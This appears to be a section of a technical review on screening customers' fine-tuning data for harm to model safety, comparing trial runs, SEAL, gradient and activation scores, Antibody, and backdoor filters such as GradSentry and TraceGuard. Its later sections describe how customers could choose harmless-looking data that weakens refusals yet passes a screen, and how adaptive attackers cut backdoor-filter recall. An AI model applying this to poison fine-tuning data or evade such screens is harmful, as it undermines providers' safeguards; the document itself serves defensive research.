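Scoring single examples might miss a fault that is spread thinly through a dataset, as sycophancy may be. A trial run can still detect such a fault because it measures the effect of the whole dataset. The provider trains a copy of the model on the customer's file, tests the copy on harmful requests and discards it. GradShield starts in much the same way, but a model that passes goes to the customer.

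A trial run doesn't depend on any theory about gradients or activations, and it can test for any behaviour the provider knows how to measure. But it requires training a model, and it gives only one noisy number for the whole file.

### Cutting the file into slices

To find which examples make the model less safe, the provider can split the file into slices and train a separate model on each. Training on ten slices takes about as much computing as training once on the whole file, but the provider then has ten models to test. If one slice produces an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% and the others barely change the model, the provider has narrowed the search to a tenth of the file and can split that slice again.

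Running a trial on each slice of a dataset works only if the bad examples are concentrated in some of the slices. In a shuffled file, every slice has about the same share of them, so the results all look alike. It makes more sense to slice by source, topic or risk score. The SQSD experiments sliced by score, into five bands, and Xiao and Aranguri got their largest improvement when they grouped answers by the model that wrote them.

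Trials on small slices can also miss harm that builds up. In the LoRA experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples did no harm to Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, while 5,000 badly weakened them. If a provider cut those 5,000 examples into 50 slices of 100, every slice would probably pass. A short run may also end before the sudden collapse that the SQSD team observed. Repeating a slice's examples to match the length of the full job would help, but many passes over the same few examples can do damage that one pass would not.

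Alternatively, the provider can train on everything except one slice, repeating this for each slice. With ten equal slices, this takes nine times as much computing as a single full run. The method also fails when the harm is repeated throughout the file. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing a random fifth of the career advice made no difference, so leaving out random slices one at a time would have made all of them look harmless.

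Testing a slice of a dataset can also overstate the harm of the whole. Training on a random 5% of that career advice misaligned the model slightly more than training on the full set did. A slice's result can therefore help the provider decide which data to examine, but the provider still has to test a model trained on the data it plans to keep.

### How much of the result is noise?

If a model's true ASR is *p* and the test uses *n* independent requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

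$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true ASR of 10%, 100 requests give a standard error of 3 percentage points and 520 give 1.3. The error in the difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large, so with 100 requests each, a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance. Using the same requests for both models reduces the error in the difference somewhat.

The problem gets worse when a provider tests many slices. Suppose it tests 50 harmless slices, all with a true ASR of 10%, on 100 requests each, and flags any that score above 16%. It should expect about one false alarm from the choice of requests alone.

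Training and sampling add more variation. Fraser and colleagues asked each model the same 440 harmful questions five times, at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0, it always picks the most likely word.) The results varied between tests, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model refused to write an attack on Asian students in one test but wrote it in another.

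They also trained five models on each dataset, each with a different random seed. The largest gap between models trained on the same dataset was nine points, about twice what test noise alone would typically produce among five models. More test questions would not have removed the part of the gap due to training.

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points from the training seed and 3 points from a 100-request test. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. Testing the same model on 520 requests lowers this only to 4.2, but training four models with different seeds and averaging their scores on the 100-request test lowers it to 2.5, if their errors are independent. So once the test is reasonably large, a provider does better to spend money on another seed than on more requests.

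Repeating a trial run with several seeds can get expensive. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on about 14,600 Dolly examples for five epochs, so five seeds would have cost about $190. A provider's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it would have to pay them for every file it checked this way.

### Learning a weight for every example

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use a training run to score all the examples at once. Each customer example *z*<sub>j</sub> gets a weight σ<sub>j</sub>, which sets how much it counts in training. The method looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted file also gives a low loss on a separate set of safe answers:

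$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\,z_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\,z_j)$$

The right-hand part fits a model to the customer's *N* examples using the current weights. The left-hand part adjusts ω, the numbers that determine the weights, to lower the loss on *M* safe answers. This nesting of one optimisation inside another is called bilevel optimisation.

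Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every adjustment to the weights, so SEAL updates the weights and two copies of the model together. One copy trains on the safe answers and the weighted customer data, and the other trains on the weighted customer data alone. If the first copy fits a customer example worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with the safe answers, and SEAL lowers its weight.

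If a cake recipe has a loss of 1.3 in both copies, the gap is zero and the recipe's weight does not change. If an answer about picking locks has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, the gap is 0.8 and the answer's weight falls. After the weights are final, the provider keeps the examples with the highest weights and trains a fresh model on them.

The published experiments used a lighter version that leaves out the second copy. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every customer example almost perfectly, which would make the second loss close to zero. Without the second copy, the recipe loses weight in proportion to its loss of 1.3, although it conflicts with nothing. A difficult but harmless maths answer with a loss of 2.5 is penalised more than the lock-picking answer. The assumption is doubtful for a LoRA run of two or three epochs, and it probably causes SEAL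 to partly filter out whatever the model predicts poorly.

The paper shows three of the lowest-ranked examples from its Llama-3 experiment. One is about training a dog to attack people. Another is a harmless sentence saying that the European University Association is based in Brussels.

### A random fifth is nearly as safe

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, a public dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. They trained a model on the 80% of examples that SEAL ranked highest, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a model trained on the full mixture. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new model, so 50% means no difference. SafeInstr, the defence that adds safety examples, is again included for comparison.

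| Training data | Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca tasks | Merlinite-7B, harmful requests | Merlinite-7B, SlimOrca tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Whole file plus SafeInstr | 64.5% | 54.2% | 62.9% | 53.6% |
| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 61.5% | 55.8% |
| SEAL's top 80% plus SafeInstr | 77.3% | 53.9% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

SEAL clearly beats random selection on harmful requests, and combining it with SafeInstr does better still. However, a preference rate can't be converted into an attack success rate (ASR), because GPT-4 has to pick a winner even when both models refuse a request.

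The set-up also favoured SEAL. The "safe" answers were 112,000 other examples from SlimOrca, the same source as the harmless part of the file, so SEAL could have done well by recognising SlimOrca's style. And the file was 19.6% unsafe, almost exactly the share that SEAL removed, but a provider would not normally know the unsafe share in advance.

When Shen and colleagues used a harmless file and took the safe answers from a different dataset, SEAL's advantage mostly disappeared. On harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random selection. On a second safety test, it did slightly better with SEAL, scoring 52.0% against 50.2%. SEAL has therefore not yet shown much benefit on ordinary data that weakens refusals without looking harmful.

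The researchers also varied how much data they kept for Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral-7B. They learned the weights on a smaller model, either Pythia-2.8B or Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), to save compute. Gains in the next table are percentage points above 50%, and safety gains are averaged over two tests.

| Share kept | Chosen by | Safety gain | Task gain | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
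| 80% | Random | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 hours |
| 80% | SEAL on Pythia | 15.7 | 4.8 | 27 hours |
| 80% | SEAL on Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 hours |
| 20% | Random | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 hours |
| 20% | SEAL on Pythia | 14.5 | 4.7 | 17 hours |
| 20% | SEAL on Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 hours |

Training on a random fifth of the data was as good for safety as training on SEAL's best fifth, even though the random fifth must have contained about 4,400 of the unsafe conversations. Most of the safety benefit evidently came from the shorter run. When 80% of the data is kept, SEAL's selection adds 11 to 14 points over random choice. At 20%, it helps only with the customer's task, by a point or two.

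Training on the whole file took 16 hours, and using SEAL to keep 80% of it roughly doubled the time. Shen and colleagues point out that the selection only has to be done once if many models train on the same data. But SEAL's weights are specific to one file, and a fine-tuning company gets a new file from nearly every customer.

The table shows that a smaller model can choose useful data for a larger one, but the researchers never learned the data weights on Merlinite itself, so the table can't show how much is lost by using the smaller model.

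### Small models can rank datasets wrongly

AI companies have long used small models to choose data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a dataset that looks better on a small model stays better on a large one. The paper measures capability, mainly by how well a model predicts ordinary text, and does not cover safety, but screening datasets for safety raises much the same question.

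Researchers compared 23 datasets on GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and on Pythia with 1 billion. For the larger model, they tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, as a company would. When they trained the small model with a standard learning rate, the two models produced very different rankings of the datasets.

The problem came from the learning rate as well as model size. In one comparison, the researchers trained the small model on a web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate, and the other version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Other settings, such as batch size, affected the rankings less.

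A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

where *a* measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the one that would improve the test result, and *c* measures the curvature along the step. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 3 and *c* = 100, while B has *a* = 2 and *c* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.025 and B by 0.0195, so A looks better. At 0.05, A still lowers it by 0.025, but B lowers it by 0.0875.

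Wang and colleagues recommend training the small model at a very low learning rate, where the curvature term has little effect. The rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95 when the rate was at least 30 times lower than standard. They also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that a low enough rate preserves the order of the datasets as the network gets wider.

Using a very low learning rate for trial runs would be risky in safety screening. The method was meant to find the data with the most potential once the settings have been tuned, but a provider needs to know how much damage a file will do at the settings the customer has chosen. At a very low learning rate, a trial run measures much the same thing as a first-step gradient score, and it could miss the later collapse for the same reason. If the theory by Springer and colleagues is right, curvature causes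 initially harmless training to become dangerous.

A very low learning rate may also make the damage too small to distinguish from noise. In the SQSD experiments, the bands stayed in order at a fifth of the usual rate, but the worst band did far less harm. Measuring the loss on harmful answers, which changes smoothly, would probably detect small effects better than counting refusals.

### Borrowed scores for lost refusals

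The SQSD experiments give the best evidence that safety scores carry over from one model to another. Examples were scored with one model, and another was trained on five bands of 1,000 examples each, from the highest scores to the lowest. The first row uses Alpaca data and the others use Dolly data.

| Scores from | Model trained | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
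| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 27.3% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate falls from each band to the next, except for a tie with the 14B model. A provider could apparently score a file with an 8B model and use the ranking for a model four times as large.

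However, borrowed scores were worse at finding safe data in one case. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the Dolly examples that Qwen had ranked safest, its ASR was 28.0%, compared with 4.7% when Llama's own scores were used. The bands ranked most dangerous were almost equally harmful, at 79.6% and 79.8%. Qwen's scores would therefore have worked fairly well for removing the worst examples but poorly for choosing a safe subset.

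Reddy and colleagues used a much smaller model to score the data. They built SafeTulu by filtering data with the gradients of Qwen3-0.6B. Training on SafeTulu made four other models more resistant to jailbreaks, including Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 13 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model improved the most under the GCG attack.

The four models started from very different ASRs, and all of them used data scored by another model, so the results don't establish that scores work best within a model family. In their earlier test with maths problems, Reddy and colleagues found that shrinking the scoring model reduced accuracy too much. A larger scorer might therefore have produced a better SafeTulu.

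### Borrowed scores for bad advice

The results for emergent misalignment are less encouraging. The EleutherAI team computed influence scores for the same bad advice with Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. On the automotive advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and educational advice, some correlations were negative, so examples that ranked as more harmful with one model tended to rank as less harmful with the other.

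Randomness in training explains little of this. Scores from the same model trained with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If noise limits the measured correlation between two rankings to 0.8, a measured correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a true one of about 0.56.

Since nobody knows the true influence of any example, the team also filtered the data using influence scores from another model and retrained. Removing the fifth of examples with the highest scores generally helped, but less than when the scores came from the model being trained. This held for OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

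Choosing a scorer from the same model family did not reliably fix the problem. The best scores from another model sometimes came from a different family, and a larger scorer was not always better. Within Qwen 2.5, the 14B model's scores worked best on the 7B model, but they had only about half the effect of the 7B model's own scores.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured success. Suppose scores borrowed from another model correlate at 0.45 with a model's own scores, and both follow bell curves. If the provider sorts a file into fifths by the borrowed scores, the fifths will average 0.63, 0.24, 0, −0.24 and −0.63 standard deviations on the model's own scores. These averages are in perfect order even though the two models disagree about many individual examples, so the orderly SQSD bands don't rule out correlations as weak as those for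 automotive advice. However, the borrowed scores filter less effectively than the model's own scores, whose top fifth would average 1.40.

That can't explain negative correlations. The variety of the data may matter. Dolly, Alpaca and Tulu 3 contain many kinds of task and answer, and different models may rank these broad kinds similarly. A file of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice varies much less, so its ranking depends on finer distinctions, which are less likely to be consistent across models.

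The behaviour probably matters as well. Developers train most chat models to refuse similar requests, often in similar words, so the same data may weaken those refusals in similar ways across models. A general turn towards bad behaviour may depend more on what each model learned earlier. The insecure-code experiment by Reddy and colleagues fits this, because its results depended heavily on which model's gradients were paired with which model's harmful answers.

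The scoring targets also differed. Reddy and colleagues used one fixed collection of harmful answers for SafeTulu, while influence scores for emergent misalignment use a misaligned model's answers as targets. If two models misbehave in different ways, their scores will differ even if the models would respond identically to each training example. Scoring one varied file for both refusals and emergent misalignment, with the same method and target answers, would help separate these explanations.

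### Using a small model to judge a whole file

A provider deciding whether to accept a file needs to know how much harm it will do, but the amount of harm carries over between models less well than the ranking of examples does. Fine-tuning on the band of Dolly examples with the highest Qwen3-8B scores gave an ASR of 71.3% for that model, 55.1% for the 14B version and 28.9% for the 32B version. A provider with a limit of 40% would reject this data after a trial run on either smaller model, even though the 32B model stays under the limit.

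Models of similar size can differ just as much. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the same 5,000 Alpaca examples did serious damage to the safety of Llama-3.1-8B but barely affected that of Qwen2.5-7B. A provider that used Llama as the trial model for Qwen would get a false alarm, and one that used Qwen as the trial model for Llama would miss a serious problem.

A small model might not show the harm at all. Every model in the EleutherAI study, down to about 1 billion parameters, became misaligned when trained on bad advice, so a trial run on a small model could have caught those files. But the insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's study consistently misaligned only two very large models. A trial run on a small model would miss the harm in data like that, however many seeds the provider ran.

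## Customers who choose their data to pass the screen

A trial run on a small model can miss harm by accident, and some customers may look for data that a screen will miss. In nearly all the experiments described so far, nobody chose the data to pass a screen, so those experiments give little evidence about such customers.

### Three kinds of customer

A furniture shop that weakens a model's refusals by accident doesn't change its data to pass the screen, so results on some ordinary datasets should carry over fairly well to others. The tests of SQSD, LARF, DataShield and the original two-anchor gradient score use Alpaca and Dolly to represent this kind of customer's data.

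Other customers upload plainly bad data, on purpose or not, without disguising it. GradShield's main tests cover this case, as do SEAL's mixture of instructions and unsafe conversations and the bad-advice files in the EleutherAI experiments. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also tests it, using files in which 5% to 25% of the examples pair a harmful request with a compliant answer.

A more difficult customer knows that the provider screens data, and selects or edits examples to pass. Tests of effect scores barely cover this case. The identity-shift examples come closest, because they contain no harmful answers, but Qi and colleagues wrote them years before GradShield existed. GradShield's test with altered opening words tried a single disguise. (SafeTulu represents none of these customers, since it filtered a developer's own training mixture.)

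### Using a score to choose dangerous data

If a score can identify harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, an attacker can use it to choose them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the SQSD paper, acknowledges this in its impact statement and asks other researchers to develop training methods that use such scores to preserve safety. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about its filter for image-text data. Keeping a model's weights private offers limited protection, because SQSD's rankings partly carry over from one model to another and an attacker could score examples on a different model. Providers could use the same property to screen data with a small model.

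Still, a provider can easily remove the examples rated dangerous by the score it uses, so those examples mainly threaten providers that rely on content filters alone. To pass an effect score, a customer needs examples that do harm but score low, and these seem to be uncommon in ordinary data. In SQSD's main tests, training on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data gave an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in 10 of the 12 settings, and 13.8% in the worst.

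A screen's average catch rate on ordinary data can greatly overstate how well it works against a customer who searches for dangerous examples it misses. Suppose that 1% of a million public examples are dangerous and a screen catches 99% of those. An honest customer who takes 1,000 examples at random gets about ten dangerous ones, and the screen usually removes them all. But the screen misses 100 dangerous examples across the full million, and a customer who could identify those 100 could submit only them, in which case the screen would catch none.

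### Many small effects

Most of the scores described so far rate examples one at a time, but harm can build up across a file. Guo and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on 256 safety examples, which lowered its ASR to 0%. When they then fine-tuned it with LoRA on Alpaca examples that nobody had selected for harm, its ASR was 0.1% with 100 examples and 21.2% with 5,000.

A threshold on each example's score doesn't limit a file's total score. Suppose a provider removes every example that scores above 1. A file of 10,000 examples that each score 0.2 passes with a total of 2,000, while a file of ten examples that each score 50 loses all ten, even though its total is only 500. The provider could also cap the total, since first-order effects add up as long as the weights barely move, but this wouldn't work with SQSD or the normalised two-anchor score, which discard the size of each gradient.

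Adding up scores also assumes that one example's effect doesn't depend on the others in the file. The curvature argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a reason to doubt this.

### How harmless training can turn towards harm

Let *G* be the average gradient of the customer's file at the original weights θ₀, again meaning the direction in which training moves the weights, so that following *G* lowers the loss. Let *H* be the Hessian of the average loss on that file. If training follows the gradient continuously for a short time *t*, the weights move by

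$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx tG-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2HG$$

A first-order score uses only *tG*. The second term describes how the direction of training changes as the weights move. Even if *G* has no component in a direction that matters for safety, *HG* can have one.

A score computed at the start of training can rate a file as harmless even though training on it later affects safety. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, and only *b* affects safety. If the customer's loss is −*a* − *ab*, changing *b* makes no difference to the loss at the start, so the first training step moves only *a*. Once *a* is positive, raising *b* lowers the loss too. With a learning rate of 0.1, *b* is 0 after the first step, then 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 after the next three.

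The second term also shows why examples can't always be judged separately. Both *H* and *G* are averages over the file's *N* examples, so

$$HG=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}H_i\,g_j$$

Each term in the sum combines one example's curvature with another's gradient. A file of 10,000 examples has 100 million such pairs. A score computed from one example alone leaves out every pair that involves two different examples.

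Springer and colleagues assume in their proof that the first step is nearly perpendicular to the safety-critical directions and that the curvature term then pushes the weights into those directions. A nearly perpendicular start is plausible for training unrelated to safety, because a random direction in a model with 8 billion weights would on average have only about one part in 80 million of its squared length in any given set of 100 directions.

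### How far the curvature argument goes

The proof gives a lower bound on movement in the safety-critical directions. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound is

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t$$

where γ measures the push from curvature and ε limits how far the first step may point into those directions. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is negative until *t* = 0.2, so it guarantees nothing before then. The result also holds only up to some training time that the theorem doesn't specify. It therefore doesn't establish how much safety a model would lose over thousands of steps.

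The larger gap is that Springer and colleagues never measure γ, because it would take too much computation. They do confirm, in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, that a few directions account for most of the safety-related curvature. Their overlap score measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along those directions. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but they compute it from the weight changes after training.

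The overlap score also failed on the dataset most relevant here, 100 Alpaca examples chosen with the gradient score of He and colleagues. Full fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but their overlap score did not clearly differ from that of ordinary data. Springer and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's variety or noise from compressing the weights may explain this. With LoRA, the chosen examples made this model no more harmful than random ones did (1.18 compared with 1.31), so an attacker's selection may also fail when the training method changes.

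Guo and colleagues provide some independent evidence that measurements at the starting weights go out of date. They estimated how sharply the probability of refusals responds to changes in the weights. In a model with extra safety training, fine-tuning every weight on 100 Alpaca examples made this sensitivity 11.2 times as high in one matrix of the final layer. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding sensitivity for those answers became only 1.2 times as high. However, they measured the curvature of the safety objective, whereas γ depends on the curvature of the customer's loss, so the finding supports the general worry about measuring at the starting weights but doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism.

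The argument shows that a low first-step score can't guarantee safety, but not how often such a score is misleading in practice. Springer and colleagues overstate their case when they call the effect invisible to all existing defences, because a safety test after training measures the finished model, including any effects of curvature.

### Updating the weights of examples during training

Antibody avoids relying on a score from the starting weights by recalculating each example's importance at every training step. It compares how likely the current model is to write the customer's answer *y* and a standard refusal *y*<sub>ref</sub>:

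$$r_i=\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i)}{p(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The sum runs over the examples in the current batch. If a harmless answer has *r* = 2 and a harmful one has *r* = −3, their weights in a batch of two are 0.993 and 0.007, so the harmful example has almost no influence. As written, the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so it probably also gives long answers too little weight.

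The full method includes special safety training before the customer's job. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, of which 80% were school maths and 20% were harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, a moderation model flagged 23.9% of the answers to harmful requests. The first part of the safety training cut this to 13.0%, adding the changing weights cut it to 4.4%, and a further addition to the safety training cut it to 1.2%. The rate stayed below 10% even when the job ran for 100 epochs.

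That is strong evidence that the weighting works against plainly bad data, but it is unlikely to stop data that looks harmless. A safety-trained model assigns a much higher probability to a cake recipe than to a refusal to give one, so the recipe gets a high weight no matter how much training on it weakens the model's refusals to other requests.

### Harm outside the test

Every effect score needs a target, such as a set of harmful answers or GradShield's two words. Both the score and a safety test with the same target can miss harm to other behaviour, as with GradShield and bad medical advice. A test that covers behaviour the score doesn't target would give a provider more protection.

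A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, can pass an ordinary safety test, and GradShield explicitly excludes such triggers from its scope. Some researchers therefore search the data before training for examples that would teach the trigger.

### GradSentry keeps its recall against one strategy

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at the shape of each example's gradient. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which a standard calculation splits into separate patterns with strengths called singular values. GradSentry takes the 16 largest from the model's final layer, divides them by their sum to get shares *p*<sub>j</sub>, and computes

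$$\text{entropy}=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The filter scores each example by how evenly its gradient is spread over different patterns. The score is 1 if all the patterns are equally strong and near 0 if one dominates. Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor example has to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more patterns. The filter looks for a gap between two peaks in the distribution of scores and removes every example above the gap.

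The filter caught every poisoned example in tests on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor. When the datasets contained no poison, it kept more than 99% of the examples in three of them and 89% in the fourth.

Zhao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the score and threshold worked. The attacker used one strategy, at two strengths, to dilute the warning signs in the gradients, and recall remained 100% on all four datasets. They limit their claim to that strategy and leave direct optimisation against the score for future work. A test of one strategy can't establish their more general statement that any change which keeps a backdoor effective will keep its signature.

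The result is even weaker evidence about safety screening. All the poisoned answers ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, which a search for repeated text could probably have found. The researchers say this ending dominates the gradient. Ordinary data that weaken refusals have no shared ending, and the experiments didn't test whether GradSentry can find them.

### TraceGuard fails against one adaptation

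TraceGuard assumes that attackers can disguise bad examples, but that these examples must still pull the model in the same direction. It therefore compares examples across the whole dataset. It uses fixed image and text models to measure, for instance, whether pictures with similar content have similar captions and whether a phrase recurs unusually often. It then ranks the examples on several such measures and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking.

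Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method. One adaptation cut the share of poisoned examples removed from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Another adaptation, applied to a different attack, cut the share removed to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. In that case, hiding the examples made the attack mostly ineffective, as expected from the idea behind TraceGuard.

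Recall was also a poor guide to harm in one of the original 19 set-ups. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples, but the 9% it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% before.

These attacks teach models false links between images and text, and TraceGuard doesn't estimate how training affects refusals, so the fall to 12.67% doesn't predict how GradShield or SQSD would do. But it does show that excellent average recall on fixed attacks can disappear when the attacker adapts. The published results for effect scores come from fixed datasets, so they can't rule out a similar fall.

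### What an adequate test would contain

An adequate test would use harmless-looking data that weaken refusals, because effect scores have their clearest advantage over content filters on such data. The testers would act as customers who know the score and threshold, and would optimise their data directly against them. They would also act as customers who know less, such as those who learn only whether a job passed. A provider should judge the screen by its worst result, since a real attacker would use whichever approach works best.

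Testing each attempt to get past the screen takes at least two training runs. The first is done without the screen, to check that the chosen data still do harm. The second uses only the data that pass the screen, to measure how much harm remains. Without the first run, the adaptation that cut TraceGuard's recall to 1% would look like a complete defeat of the filter. Both runs need several random seeds and the full range of learning rates and training lengths that customers can choose. The safety test should use requests that were not used to build the score, and should cover bad advice and insecure code as well as refusals.

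The testers also have to run ordinary customers' files through the same screen at the same threshold. Otherwise, a provider could get a perfect result by rejecting every job.

Finally, the test should allow as many attempts as the real service does. If a bad file has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

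A customer who learns from each rejection would probably get better at choosing data that passes the screen. A provider can reduce this risk by limiting repeated submissions and reviewing accounts with several rejected jobs.

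## How the methods compare on accuracy, false alarms and cost

Published comparisons are much simpler than a test against determined customers. Most papers on effect scores compare a new method with a few earlier ones on the same ordinary data, and the new method usually ranks first. Results for the earlier methods vary too much between papers to support an overall ranking, but a few patterns recur.

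### The same score can do very well or fail

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* has the widest comparison, with five rival scores put through the same five-band test as SQSD. One of these scores is based only on the content of the text and comes from a reward model, a language model trained to rate how harmful an answer is. The table shows how many percentage points higher the attack success rate (ASR) was after training on the top band than after training on the bottom band. A negative number means that ASR was higher after training on the band rated safest.

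| Score | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 68.7 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 44.9 | 29.8 | 55.3 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 42.5 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 44.5 |
| Reward model | 54.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 44.4 | 18.2 | 43.8 |
| LARF | 83.1 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 33.8 |
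| Two-anchor gradient | −12.2 | −3.5 | 39.6 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −0.7 | 6.7 |
| Gradient size and answer length | 27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | 38.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 | 6.5 |
| Similarity to harmful activations | −16.0 | 6.2 | 23.3 | −22.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 0.6 |

SQSD's two versions average 49.9 points, compared with 43.8 for the reward model. With the Aegis direction alone, SQSD performs almost the same as the reward model.

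LARF's results vary the most. With Dolly, its top band gave an ASR of 84.2% on Qwen3-8B, the highest of any method, but 1.3% on Llama-2. The two-anchor gradient score put all five Dolly bands in the right order on Llama-3.1-8B but failed on Qwen3-8B, where its top band gave 3.5% and its middle band 38.7%.

Some of this probably comes from how the SQSD team reimplemented the other methods. Their version of the gradient score subtracts two safe anchors instead of one, and their description doesn't mention stopping after ten tokens. Their version of LARF compares activations by inner product instead of cosine, so the length of an activation affects the score. For Llama-2, the LARF search selected layer 11, the earliest layer it tried. The best layer may well be earlier, in which case LARF failed because the search started too late.

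The five-band test also selects a much larger share of the data than the original experiments did. He and colleagues picked 100 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples, or the top 0.2%, while the top band contains 1,000 of 5,000 sampled examples, or the top 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average scores of these groups are 3.2 and 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. On Llama-2 with Alpaca, the small selection gave an ASR of 66.5%, while the top band in the SQSD comparison gave 5.3%. Training with LoRA instead of changing every weight probably explains part of that drop too. But the broad band is more relevant to a provider that plans to remove a fifth of a file.

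Even the choice of test requests can change how accurate a method appears. LARF's five Alpaca bands for Qwen3-8B were in the wrong order on the main test but in perfect order on AdvBench, where the top and bottom bands were 35.2 points apart.

Finally, the SQSD team tuned their own method more closely than the others. They switched SQSD's starting weights but describe no comparable adjustment to the other methods. Researchers know their own method's settings best and notice when it works badly, so this need not be deliberate favouritism.

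### How methods do in other teams' papers

LARF has the best record in competitors' papers, which are better evidence than a method's own paper. In one such paper, Zhang and colleagues repeated LARF's main experiment on the same three models and two datasets, training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. On DirectHarm4, four of the six attack success rates came within three percentage points of those Li and colleagues had originally reported, and all six were well above the rates after training on random examples.

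Results for the random examples were less consistent. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on them gave an ASR of 54.0% in one paper and 21.5% in the other, using Dolly in both cases. Both figures are averages over three draws, so the gap probably comes from different training settings. Figures from different papers can't show which method is better, even when the model, data and test have the same names.

The next table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B. For each score, they trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, and on 10,000 examples without the top fifth.

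| Score | Alpaca: highest | Alpaca: lowest | Alpaca: filtered | Dolly: highest | Dolly: lowest | Dolly: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 40.3% | 18.8% | not tested | 40.8% | 55.3% | not tested |
| Two-anchor gradient | 28.5% | 4.0% | 52.0% | 75.8% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| LARF | 38.3% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 82.8% | 5.5% | 50.3% |
| DataShield | 47.0% | 0.8% | 32.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 47.0% |

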